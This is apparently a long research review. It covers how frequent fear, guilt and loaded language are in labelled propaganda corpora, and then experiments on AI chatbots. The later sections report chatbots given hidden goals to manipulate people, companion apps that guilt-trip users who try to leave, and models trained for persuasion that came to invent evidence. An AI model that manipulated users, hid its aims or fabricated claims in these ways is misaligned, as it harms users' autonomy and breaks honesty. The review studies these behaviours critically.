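| Repetition | 767 | 16.90 | 13,000 | 3rd | 10th |

Fear moves from sixth place to third, narrowly ahead of name-calling, and its share doubles from 4.9% to 9.8%. Someone could accurately report from the same articles that fear is one of the three most common techniques or that it accounts for about one passage in twenty.

The better measure depends on the question. Counting characters is better for estimating how much frightening material people read, and counting passages for estimating how often writers chose to use a technique. However, passage counts give equal weight to a warning developed over three sentences and the single word "lefties", although the warning is arguably a bigger choice.

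#### Sentences

Counting sentences falls between these two. A long appeal to fear counts once for each sentence it spans, and several loaded words in the same sentence count as one.

Piskorski and colleagues count both passages and sentences. Across their three collections, the totals are 312 passages and 370 sentences for fear, and 1,046 passages and 978 sentences for loaded language. Loaded language is therefore 3.4 times as common as fear when passages are counted and 2.6 times as common when sentences are. Fear's rank barely changes, though. Moving from passages to sentences, it stays sixth in the Polish debates, rises from 12th to 11th in the Bulgarian ones and falls from 10th to 11th in the Telegram posts.

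#### Whole articles

The difference is larger when researchers count the articles that contain at least one appeal to fear. A long article has many passages, so a technique can be rare among passages and still appear in most articles.

According to figures for SemEval-2023 in *Towards Detecting Persuasion on Social Media* (2025), each English article in the training data contained about 16 labelled techniques, and each French one about 35. Suppose that every label has a 5% chance of being an appeal to fear, regardless of the others. The chance that an article contains at least one is then:

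1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56% for an English article

1 − 0.95³⁵ = 83% for a French article

The true figures are probably lower, because appeals to fear tend to cluster in articles about frightening subjects. Even so, these appeals could make up 5% of the techniques in a collection and still appear in half of its articles. Anyone comparing a rate for whole messages with a rate for passages has to allow for this difference in measurement and for the length of the messages.

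### Does emotive wording count?

The answer depends even more on what counts as an emotional appeal. Loaded language is emotional by definition. Name-calling gives something a label that the audience fears, hates or admires, and flag-waving plays on strong feelings about a nation or group. A researcher could reasonably include any of these:

| What counts as an emotional appeal | Share of the 2019 passages |
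|---|---|
| Appeals to fear or prejudice only | 5% |
| Also loaded language | 39% |
| Also name-calling | 56% |
| Also flag-waving | 61% |

By the broadest of these definitions, most of the techniques in the articles are emotional appeals, which may be what people mean when they say such appeals are everywhere. But loaded language includes contemptuous phrases such as "childish shouting" and glowing descriptions of a candidate, so the frequency of emotional appeals doesn't show that fear is everywhere.

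Some newer lists define emotional appeals even more broadly. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 15 features of persuasive language into appeals to reason, character and emotion. The emotional group includes scarcity, urgency and doing someone a favour so that they feel indebted. By this definition, a shop that writes "Free delivery until Friday" would be making an emotional appeal, even if no reader felt any emotion.

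Software can also confuse appeals to fear with loaded language. One program, described in *CyberWallE at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), mislabelled 36% of the appeals to fear this way. It tended to choose the most common label in uncertain cases. A count based on similar software would underestimate appeals to fear and overestimate loaded language.

#### Splitting and merging labels

A technique's rank also depends on how finely a list divides the other techniques. SemEval-2023 has separate labels for name-calling, doubt, questioning someone's reputation, accusing them of hypocrisy and linking them to a disliked group. Together these attacks on people and organisations make up about 41% of the labels in its training data, almost twice the share of loaded language. Merging the five labels would make attacks the most common technique and move fear from sixth place to fourth.

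Merging categories can also raise the rank of fear appeals directly. The 2021 memes include 42 examples labelled as appeals to fear and 43 labelled as appeals to strong emotions. Combined, they would form a category of 85 examples and rank fourth, behind smears, loaded language and name-calling. Some memes may carry both labels, which would reduce the total. In the larger set of memes, the same merger would produce the eighth most common technique, so the gain in rank depends on the collection as well as the list of techniques.

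### Guilt and shame

Pity is the emotion closest to guilt or shame on the list that Piskorski and colleagues used, and it accounts for 130 of about 7,100 passages (1.8%). An appeal to pity can make readers feel guilty, as the charity poster about Amina might, but a writer can also ask for pity without suggesting that anyone has neglected a duty.

Passages given other labels may also include moral pressure. In the Polish debates, appeals to values were the third most common technique, with 236 passages. Across the three collections, they were especially frequent in documents about abortion. A sentence such as "A decent country doesn't abandon its mothers" appeals to a value, but may also shame the people who voted the other way. The published counts don't show how often appeals to values also shamed people.

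*A Content Analysis of Guilt Appeals in Popular Magazine Advertisements* (Huhmann and Brotherton, 1997) counted guilt more directly and found guilt appeals in roughly one advertisement in twenty, with charities making particular use of them. This suggests that guilt is a regular but minority technique in advertising. The figure is not directly comparable with the 5% for fear in the news, because that is a share of labelled passages rather than of advertisements.

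A magazine count from the 1990s is a weak guide to fundraising emails or health campaigns today. There seems to be no comparable estimate for shame, since the count of confirmshaming on shopping websites covers one kind of button rather than advertising in general. Private conversation may contain far more guilt and shame appeals than any of these sources, because partners and parents know what the other person has done.

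### Why writers and speakers use these appeals

Loaded language is common almost everywhere, while fear is common in some places and rare in others. A good explanation should account for both.

#### They need little proof

A writer can frighten people about something that might happen without giving evidence that it will. Piskorski and colleagues suggest that persuaders use emotional techniques to win agreement when factual support is weak or missing.

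This fits insults and loaded words better than it fits fear. Calling a policy "disastrous" takes one word and makes no claim that is easy to check. A fear appeal usually has to describe a danger, and fear passages in the 2019 news data are about four times as long as loaded-language passages. Casting doubt on someone also needs little proof, and it was more common than fear in both the 2019 news articles and SemEval-2023.

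Climate disinformation is a partial test of the idea that fear substitutes for evidence. If it does, climate disinformation should rely heavily on fear, because a great deal of evidence contradicts it. *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* used software to compare it with disinformation about three other subjects. The odds that a technique was an appeal to fear were lower for climate change than for the other subjects (odds ratio 0.63), while the odds that it was an appeal to authority were about 11 times as high. The writers seem to have preferred to sound scientific. Many of them were also arguing that there is nothing to fear, so frightening readers would not have suited their argument.

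#### They attract clicks and shares

Publishers and social media users may choose emotional wording because it attracts attention. The best evidence on clicks comes from Upworthy, a news website that tested headlines by randomly showing visitors different ones for the same story. Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed about 105,000 versions of its stories in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%.

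This is a relative increase. If 100 people in 10,000 clicked on a headline, one more negative word would raise that to about 102. A website with millions of visitors would still have a reason to add the word.

The results for particular emotions give less support to the idea that fear sells. Words associated with sadness increased clicks, but words associated with fear slightly reduced them. Upworthy specialised in uplifting stories, so its readers may have disliked alarming headlines more than other people do. The study also counted words, so it could miss headlines that were frightening but contained no words associated with fear.

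The evidence on whether emotional language increases sharing is more disputed. Brady and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, studied more than 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional moral-emotional word (one that expresses both a moral judgement and a feeling, such as "hate") was associated with a 20% increase in retweets.

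Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) tested this model in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*. The model performed no better than a deliberately absurd one that predicted retweets from how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet. Large collections of tweets contain many accidental patterns, so a statistically significant correlation is easy to find. Brady and Van Bavel replied with a new replication and a meta-analysis, which found a smaller but still positive association.

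Neither side's data can show that moral-emotional words cause sharing, because nobody assigned the words at random. For example, people who write angrily about politics may also have more followers who like to share political posts. Moral outrage also differs from guilt and shame. Readers may be less eager to share a guilt appeal, which is meant to make them blame themselves, than a tweet that condemns a politician.

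Specific emotions probably matter more than negativity in general. Luo and colleagues cite research in which specific emotions were better predictors of a post's spread than how positive or intense the post was.

Clicks can't be the whole explanation. Loaded language was also the most common technique in the Polish parliament, where speakers don't earn money from readers, although some may hope a clip of their speech will spread online.

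#### Senders believe they work

People who write persuasive messages may use fear because they expect it to persuade. Some indirect evidence comes from people who tried to predict reactions to threatening health booklets and expected the booklets to work better than they did. If campaign staff share this intuition, they will use fear more than its results justify.

But health organisations disagree about whether fear appeals work. The labelled collections can't show whether this explanation is right, because they record what people wrote but not what the writers expected it to achieve.

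#### Dangers and wrongs are common subjects

News and politics deal with wars, diseases and crime, so writers often have something frightening to describe. The comparison of disinformation on four subjects supports this. The odds of an appeal to fear were 1.9 times as high for COVID-19 as for the others. If appeals to fear made up 5% of the techniques used on the other subjects, they would make up about 9% of those used on COVID-19.

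Some of these appeals may not have been attempts to frighten anyone. For example, the software labelled a post reading "#coronavirus this is extremely scary and terrifying" as an appeal, but its author may only have been describing how they felt. Subjects like the coronavirus therefore raise the count partly by giving people more fear to express.

A dangerous subject isn't enough to make fear appeals common. The war in Ukraine was the topic of 52% of the Bulgarian parliamentary documents and 58% of the Russian Telegram documents, yet fear appeals made up only 2.8% and 3.9% of their techniques. Disinformation about the war also contained fear appeals about as often as disinformation about other subjects did on average. Writers instead used the war to attack an enemy, accusing the West of hypocrisy and linking Ukrainians to Nazis.

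#### Labellers notice emotion easily

Some techniques may look common because others are harder to spot. Piskorski and colleagues report that labellers struggled most with techniques such as straw man arguments, red herrings, false equivalence and deliberate vagueness. Recognising a straw man, unlike recognising an insult, requires a labeller to remember what the opponent said and notice that the speaker has distorted it.

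If labellers miss many of the subtler techniques, the shares of the other techniques will be too high. Labellers found only 15 straw men among 7,485 passages (0.2%) in the 2019 news articles, compared with 152 among about 7,100 (2.1%) in the Slavic collections. The Telegram posts had the highest share (5.5%), so parliamentary debates, which give speakers more opponents to misrepresent, may not fully explain the difference. Differences in how the two teams trained and checked their labellers may also be responsible.

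This explanation, too, works better for loaded language than for fear. Piskorski and colleagues tested a simple program that identified techniques from short sequences of letters. On the 0-to-1 scale described earlier, it scored 0.68 for loaded language in Polish but only 0.15 for fear. It did better on name-calling (0.37), although it had half as many examples to learn from. Appeals to fear apparently have less distinctive wording, so labellers have to understand that a calm sentence describes a danger, and they may overlook some appeals as a result.

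### Why a weak technique can still be common

How often a technique appears doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind. A technique can be common because it takes little effort, is profitable or is easy to notice, and the most persuasive technique could be rare because few people have the evidence or skill to use it.

Fear and guilt appeals have small average effects, and many individual messages do worse than a neutral one, so other explanations of their use are needed. One is that they attract attention, which earns a website money through clicks even if readers finish the article unconvinced. Dangerous subjects and the habits of labellers would also produce the same counts even if the appeals had no persuasive effect.

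A weak technique can also be worthwhile if it takes little effort. Suppose a charity emails 200,000 people and adds a sentence meant to make them feel guilty. If the sentence persuades one more person in every thousand to donate, the charity gains 200 donations for a few minutes' work. It might also lose supporters who resent the pressure, but it will notice the extra donations before it notices that some people have stopped opening its emails.

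The explanation that senders believe fear and guilt appeals work is the one most exposed to contrary evidence, because senders who measured their results should gradually abandon appeals that don't work. But many never run a comparison, and they can easily credit a frightening campaign with a rise in vaccinations that followed it. Senders who test several versions may have good reason to continue, because the effects vary so widely that the best of ten guilt appeals could be much more persuasive than the average one.

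## Fear and guilt in conversations with AI models

A chatbot can adapt its appeals to each person's replies, trying guilt on one person and a calm argument on another, whereas a charity has to write its email before anyone replies. In experiments, chatbots with a hidden goal have often changed what people believed or chose, but there is little evidence that fear or guilt caused these changes.

### Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

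Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025. The 10,101 participants lived in the UK, the US or India, and each discussed public policy, finance or health. In the policy experiments, they considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments, they compared two food supplements.

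Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

- **Told to manipulate:** Gemini had a hidden goal, such as winning support for facial recognition, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
- **Hidden goal only:** Gemini had the same kind of goal but no instructions to use the cues. Its instructions also told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
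- **Cards:** Participants turned over cards with short arguments on them and never talked to an AI model. The cards favoured one side too.

People in the first two groups exchanged at least five messages with Gemini. Everyone then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented.

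Some participants started out on the opposite side from the one that Gemini or the cards favoured. This is how many of them changed sides:

| Subject | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

Gemini clearly did better than the cards on policy and finance. It also had some influence on what people did. About 40% of those who discussed a policy with Gemini signed the petition, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. Donations rose from 12% to 15%, which could be due to chance.

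These gaps don't measure the effect of manipulation, because a conversation differs from a set of cards in other ways. People could ask Gemini questions and get answers to their own objections. A fairer comparison would add a group who talked to a version of Gemini that openly argued for the same side using only honest arguments.

The poor results on health may have been due as much to the cards as to Gemini. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training limited it mostly to the information in its instructions.

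Indian participants also responded differently from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more willing to act, even though the conversations and cards strengthened their existing opinions less often.

#### More manipulation, little more persuasion

In the policy conversations, an automated judge checked Gemini's replies for Google DeepMind's eight manipulative cues, which include fear and guilt. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a hidden goal.

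The instruction more than tripled the cue rate but made no detectable difference to any of the policy results. With the instruction, 49% of people changed sides, compared with 46% without it, and 40% signed the petition, compared with 39% without it.

The instruction did affect some results on the other two subjects. In health, 55% of people changed sides when Gemini was told to manipulate, compared with 41% when it was only given a goal. Emotional pressure could explain the difference, but so could false claims, since Gemini was told not to deceive only in the second case. Nobody counted the cues in the health conversations, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

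People hardly seemed to notice the extra manipulation. On policy, they rated the two versions almost equally helpful (4.24 and 4.25 out of 5) and the one told to manipulate slightly less balanced (3.50 compared with 3.70).

The 8.8% figure comes from conversations in which Gemini was still given a side to argue for and told to keep that secret, so it doesn't measure Gemini's normal behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues also ran simulated conversations in which another language model played the participant. There the cue rate was 64.5% when Gemini was told to manipulate, 22.3% when it had only a hidden goal, and 1.9% when it was meant to help the participant decide. The first two rates are more than double those for real people, so the 1.9% figure may be too high as well.

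As with news articles, the share of conversations that contain a cue is higher than the share of replies that do. If each conversation had five replies, about 84% of conversations with the version told to manipulate would contain a cue, compared with about 37% for the other version. Both figures would be lower if cues cluster in the same conversations.

### Do fear and guilt backfire when a chatbot uses them?

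Appeals to fear, attacks on other groups and appeals to guilt were the most frequent cues in the policy conversations. This gives some support to the idea that fear and guilt are common tools of persuasion, but the list included only six other cues, and loaded language, the most common technique in most news collections, wasn't one of them.

People were less likely to change their beliefs or act as Gemini urged when the conversation contained an appeal to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when Gemini maligned other people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations don't establish that appeals to fear and guilt made Gemini less persuasive.

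One problem is that Gemini's replies depended on what people said. It may have turned to guilt mainly when someone kept disagreeing, in which case guilt would go with failure even if it did no harm. Suppose that 100 open-minded people and 100 stubborn ones talk to a chatbot. Half of the open-minded people change their minds, and so do a fifth of the stubborn ones, whether or not the chatbot uses guilt. The chatbot tries guilt on 20 of the open-minded people and 60 of the stubborn ones:

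| | Open-minded people who changed | Stubborn people who changed | Everyone who changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot used guilt | 10 of 20 | 12 of 60 | 22 of 80 (28%) |
| Chatbot didn't use guilt | 40 of 80 | 8 of 40 | 48 of 120 (40%) |

In this example, guilt has no effect on anyone, yet it appears to make people less likely to change. Akbulut and colleagues don't report whether Gemini behaved like this, but their correlations don't rule it out. The topic of conversation could also produce a misleading correlation. For example, facial recognition offers more material for frightening people than high-speed rail does, and people may also hold firmer views on it.

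Chance is another possible explanation. Eight cues and four outcomes give up to 32 correlations, and one or two would pass the usual test of significance even if none of the cues mattered. The researchers left out rare cues, which reduces the number of correlations, but they didn't correct for running many tests. They also revised the correlations after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

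The automated judge's labels are also unreliable for difficult replies, and the correlation for fear doesn't apply to truthful warnings, which the cue excludes.

To test whether guilt backfires, researchers would have to randomly assign which conversations could include it. The comparison between the two Gemini groups comes closer to this than the correlations do, because participants were randomly assigned to a version. It suggests that adding a mixture of cues made little difference on policy, but it can't separate the effect of guilt from that of the other cues.

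### A hidden goal may be enough

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment with 233 people. Participants considered imaginary financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful option might be to buy a product that did not exist or to respond to a conflict by blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after discussing them with a chatbot.

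People talked to one of three chatbots: a neutral one, one that was secretly trying to steer them towards a harmful option, or one that had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics. On emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral chatbot, 42.3% with the one that had only the hidden aim, and 41.5% with the one that also had the tactics.

On financial problems, both manipulative chatbots produced harmful switches in about 60% of cases. The neutral chatbot's rate was much lower, though the article gives it as 35.8% in its abstract and 28.3% in its results.

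The chatbot with the list rarely used guilt. Guilt trips made up 2.4% of its replies on financial problems and 5.1% on emotional ones, while attempts to make people feel good made up 29.8% and 45.8%. The experiment is therefore a weak test of guilt, but it shows that a chatbot can steer people without making them feel bad.

The tactics may have made the chatbot's hidden motive easier to notice. On financial problems, 28.9% of people mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the chatbot had the list of tactics, compared with 13.2% when it had only the aim. With about 40 people in each group, that is a difference of only about six people.

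The groups may also have been too small to reveal a real benefit from the tactics. And the chatbot without a list of tactics could still use them unprompted, as Gemini did in 8.8% of its replies, so "a hidden goal is enough" doesn't mean that the chatbot stuck to plain facts.

#### Information as a way to persuade

If emotional tactics add little, chatbots may instead persuade people by giving them information. Akbulut and colleagues cite *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025). In its large experiments, the factual richness of a model's replies best explained how well it persuaded people about politics. Tailoring the message to the person had only a small effect, and model size was not one of the main influences.

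Lin and colleagues (2025) likewise found that chatbots persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. A chatbot can present more facts than a leaflet and answer questions about them.

But persuading people with information isn't always rational persuasion. A chatbot can choose only the facts that favour its side, and it can state false claims as confidently as true ones. People misled this way may not feel fear or guilt. The finding is also about political opinions, and people may respond differently when a chatbot asks them to do something for the chatbot's sake.

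### Detectors that can't predict who will change

Software that detects manipulative wording would miss this kind of influence. Shen and colleagues, who compiled the PUPPET list of tactics, tested how well such software predicts changes in belief.

In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK discussed an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. GPT-4o was either neutral or had a hidden aim, which could be helpful or harmful (such as promoting risky investments). Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100.

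Participants' ratings moved by about 16 points on average, counting movement in either direction. People whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. A smaller replication with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash found changes of about the same size.

The researchers then ran existing detection methods on every conversation, which produced nine scores. Eight had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

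This doesn't show that manipulative wording is harmless. The outcome was the size of the change, not its direction, so a person who recoiled from a guilt trip counted the same as one who gave in. Several detectors also give only a yes or no for the whole conversation, which makes it hard to predict whether someone will move by 5 points or 50. But a company can't assume that a chatbot is safe just because a detector finds nothing manipulative in its replies.

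Four language models read each whole conversation and predicted the person's final rating. Their predictions correlated with the actual change in rating at 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but its predictions were still wrong by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 points for guessing that nobody would change.

Shen and colleagues don't report separate results for fear, guilt and shame, but their data could allow the fairer test that the Gemini conversations lacked. Whenever the chatbot had a hidden aim, a program offered it three random tactics before each reply, including one from the emotional group. By chance, some people's chatbots therefore had more opportunities to use guilt. Comparing those people with the others would avoid the problem of chatbots using guilt mainly on stubborn users.

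### Companion apps that don't want to say goodbye

Guilt is more prominent in companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they benefit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when a user tries to leave.

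In records from three chatbots, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations, and were more likely to do so in longer ones. This gives companion apps a chance to respond before the user leaves, which websites rarely have because most people never say goodbye to them.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times on each app.

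On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.ai, Replika and Talkie in between. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The clearest guilt appeals, which implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, appeared in about 8% of all farewells on the five apps. In roughly another 6%, the chatbot hinted that the user would miss something. The researchers call this fear of missing out, but it is barely a fear appeal, because the user faces no danger.

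The audit can't show that the companies planned any of this. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, and a model that imitates affectionate people may plead with someone to stay even if no one designed it to. The result for Flourish suggests that a company can avoid such replies.

#### How long people stayed

To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Participants then sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies, or with a plainer neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to quit the app:

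| Jessie's reply | Time stayed (seconds) | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something more: "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
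| Guilt: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

According to the article's abstract, manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times. This figure refers to the number of messages, which rose so steeply because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral goodbye. The largest increase in time spent was about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98.

The guilt appeal kept people 26 seconds longer than the neutral goodbye did, and many seem to have used the time to say goodbye again. Among people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving. Just over half of those who answered the guilt appeal did so politely, and some reassured Jessie as they might reassure a person.

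Guilt doesn't seem to have kept participants in the conversation. They rated how guilty, angry, curious and entertained they had felt, and guilt did not explain the extra engagement for any of the replies. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and everyone who wrote back after the hint showed some curiosity.

Anger was associated with more messages and more words, but not with more time. About a fifth of the people who answered the guilt appeal reacted negatively, as did a third of those who answered the attempt to restrain them. One person wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". This looks like reactance, and it shows why app developers shouldn't assume that every extra message means someone is enjoying the conversation.

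The guilt appeal raised people's intention to quit from 46 to 70, and their rating of whether the company deserved to be sued from 17 to 31. The hint raised neither, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked only session length would want to keep both tactics, but tracking cancellations too would give it a reason to drop the guilt appeal.

These experiments may underestimate how guilty users feel, because participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes and left when the researchers told them to. A user who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might feel much guiltier about leaving. Another experiment found no difference between conversations of 5 and 15 minutes, but it tested only the hint, which doesn't depend on closeness.

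### Training a model to persuade

A developer can reward a model whenever it changes someone's mind and let training find which tactics work, without choosing guilt or any other tactic in advance. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested how such training affects a model's methods.

Researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed set of evidence. A larger language model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict after each of three arguments. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much that likelihood rose.

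Training made the models much more persuasive. When a juror began with a 10% chance of convicting, Qwen3-4B raised that chance by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points after it. But the models also invented more evidence, going from about one piece per case at the start of training to more than six by the end.

They also used over 25% more kinds of strategy that the researchers class as misaligned, such as distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe. They kept inventing facts in conversations about houses and nutrition, which were not part of the training.

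This fits the finding that factual richness persuades people. If listeners respond to facts but can't check them, a model becomes more persuasive by making more factual claims, true or not. Training also made the models worse at recognising which claims were invented, so they weren't always lying in the ordinary sense. Teaching them to recognise invented claims almost perfectly didn't stop the models from making such claims.

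The effect of training on appeals to fear and guilt is less clear. Wei and colleagues classed appeals to guilt, fear and anger as acceptable strategies, so the 25% increase doesn't include them. Google DeepMind classes appeals to guilt as manipulative, so the same trained model could look better or worse depending on which classification a researcher used.

When the researchers reduced the reward each time a model used a misaligned strategy, both models used fewer than half as many such strategies, but they also became less persuasive than models trained without the penalty. The penalty did not apply to fear and guilt, so a model could in principle rely on them more to regain persuasiveness.

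Models might also learn different tactics from real people than from simulated ones. The trained prosecutors used phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", and the simulated juror tended to comply. A human juror might resent being told what to think, so training on simulated listeners could favour forceful wording that puts real people off. Training on real users might instead favour pleasanter, less noticeable tactics, such as the flattery in Sabour and colleagues' experiment.

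### What developers' rules cover

Google DeepMind's policy treats manipulation mainly as a capability that someone might misuse. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a model that gives someone facts for a healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push them into a harmful choice. This use of fear is the company's leading example of manipulation, although Gemini had the least influence on health topics.

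The company has added a harmful manipulation level to its Frontier Safety Framework, the rules it uses to track dangerous capabilities. The level, which is still exploratory, covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The experiments described above are part of how the company tests its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, against this level.

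Most of the guilt appeals in companion apps would fall well below both that threshold and the EU AI Act's threshold of significant harm. Losing 26 seconds is trivial for each user, even if an app did this at a million farewells and its users lost about 7,200 hours in total.

Akbulut and colleagues cite this kind of accumulation as one reason to measure small harms. They also consider an attempt at manipulation harmful even when it fails. By that standard, how often a chatbot uses manipulative cues matters even if they persuade no one. This is a stricter test than asking whether the model could cause severe harm.

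Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also addressed manipulation or related concepts in documents about their models. But there is no agreed way to measure manipulation, so a low rate in one company's report may reflect a narrower definition rather than a model that manipulates less. Google DeepMind has published its test materials so that others can use the same method, and King writes that the company plans to study voice, video and deeply held personal beliefs next.
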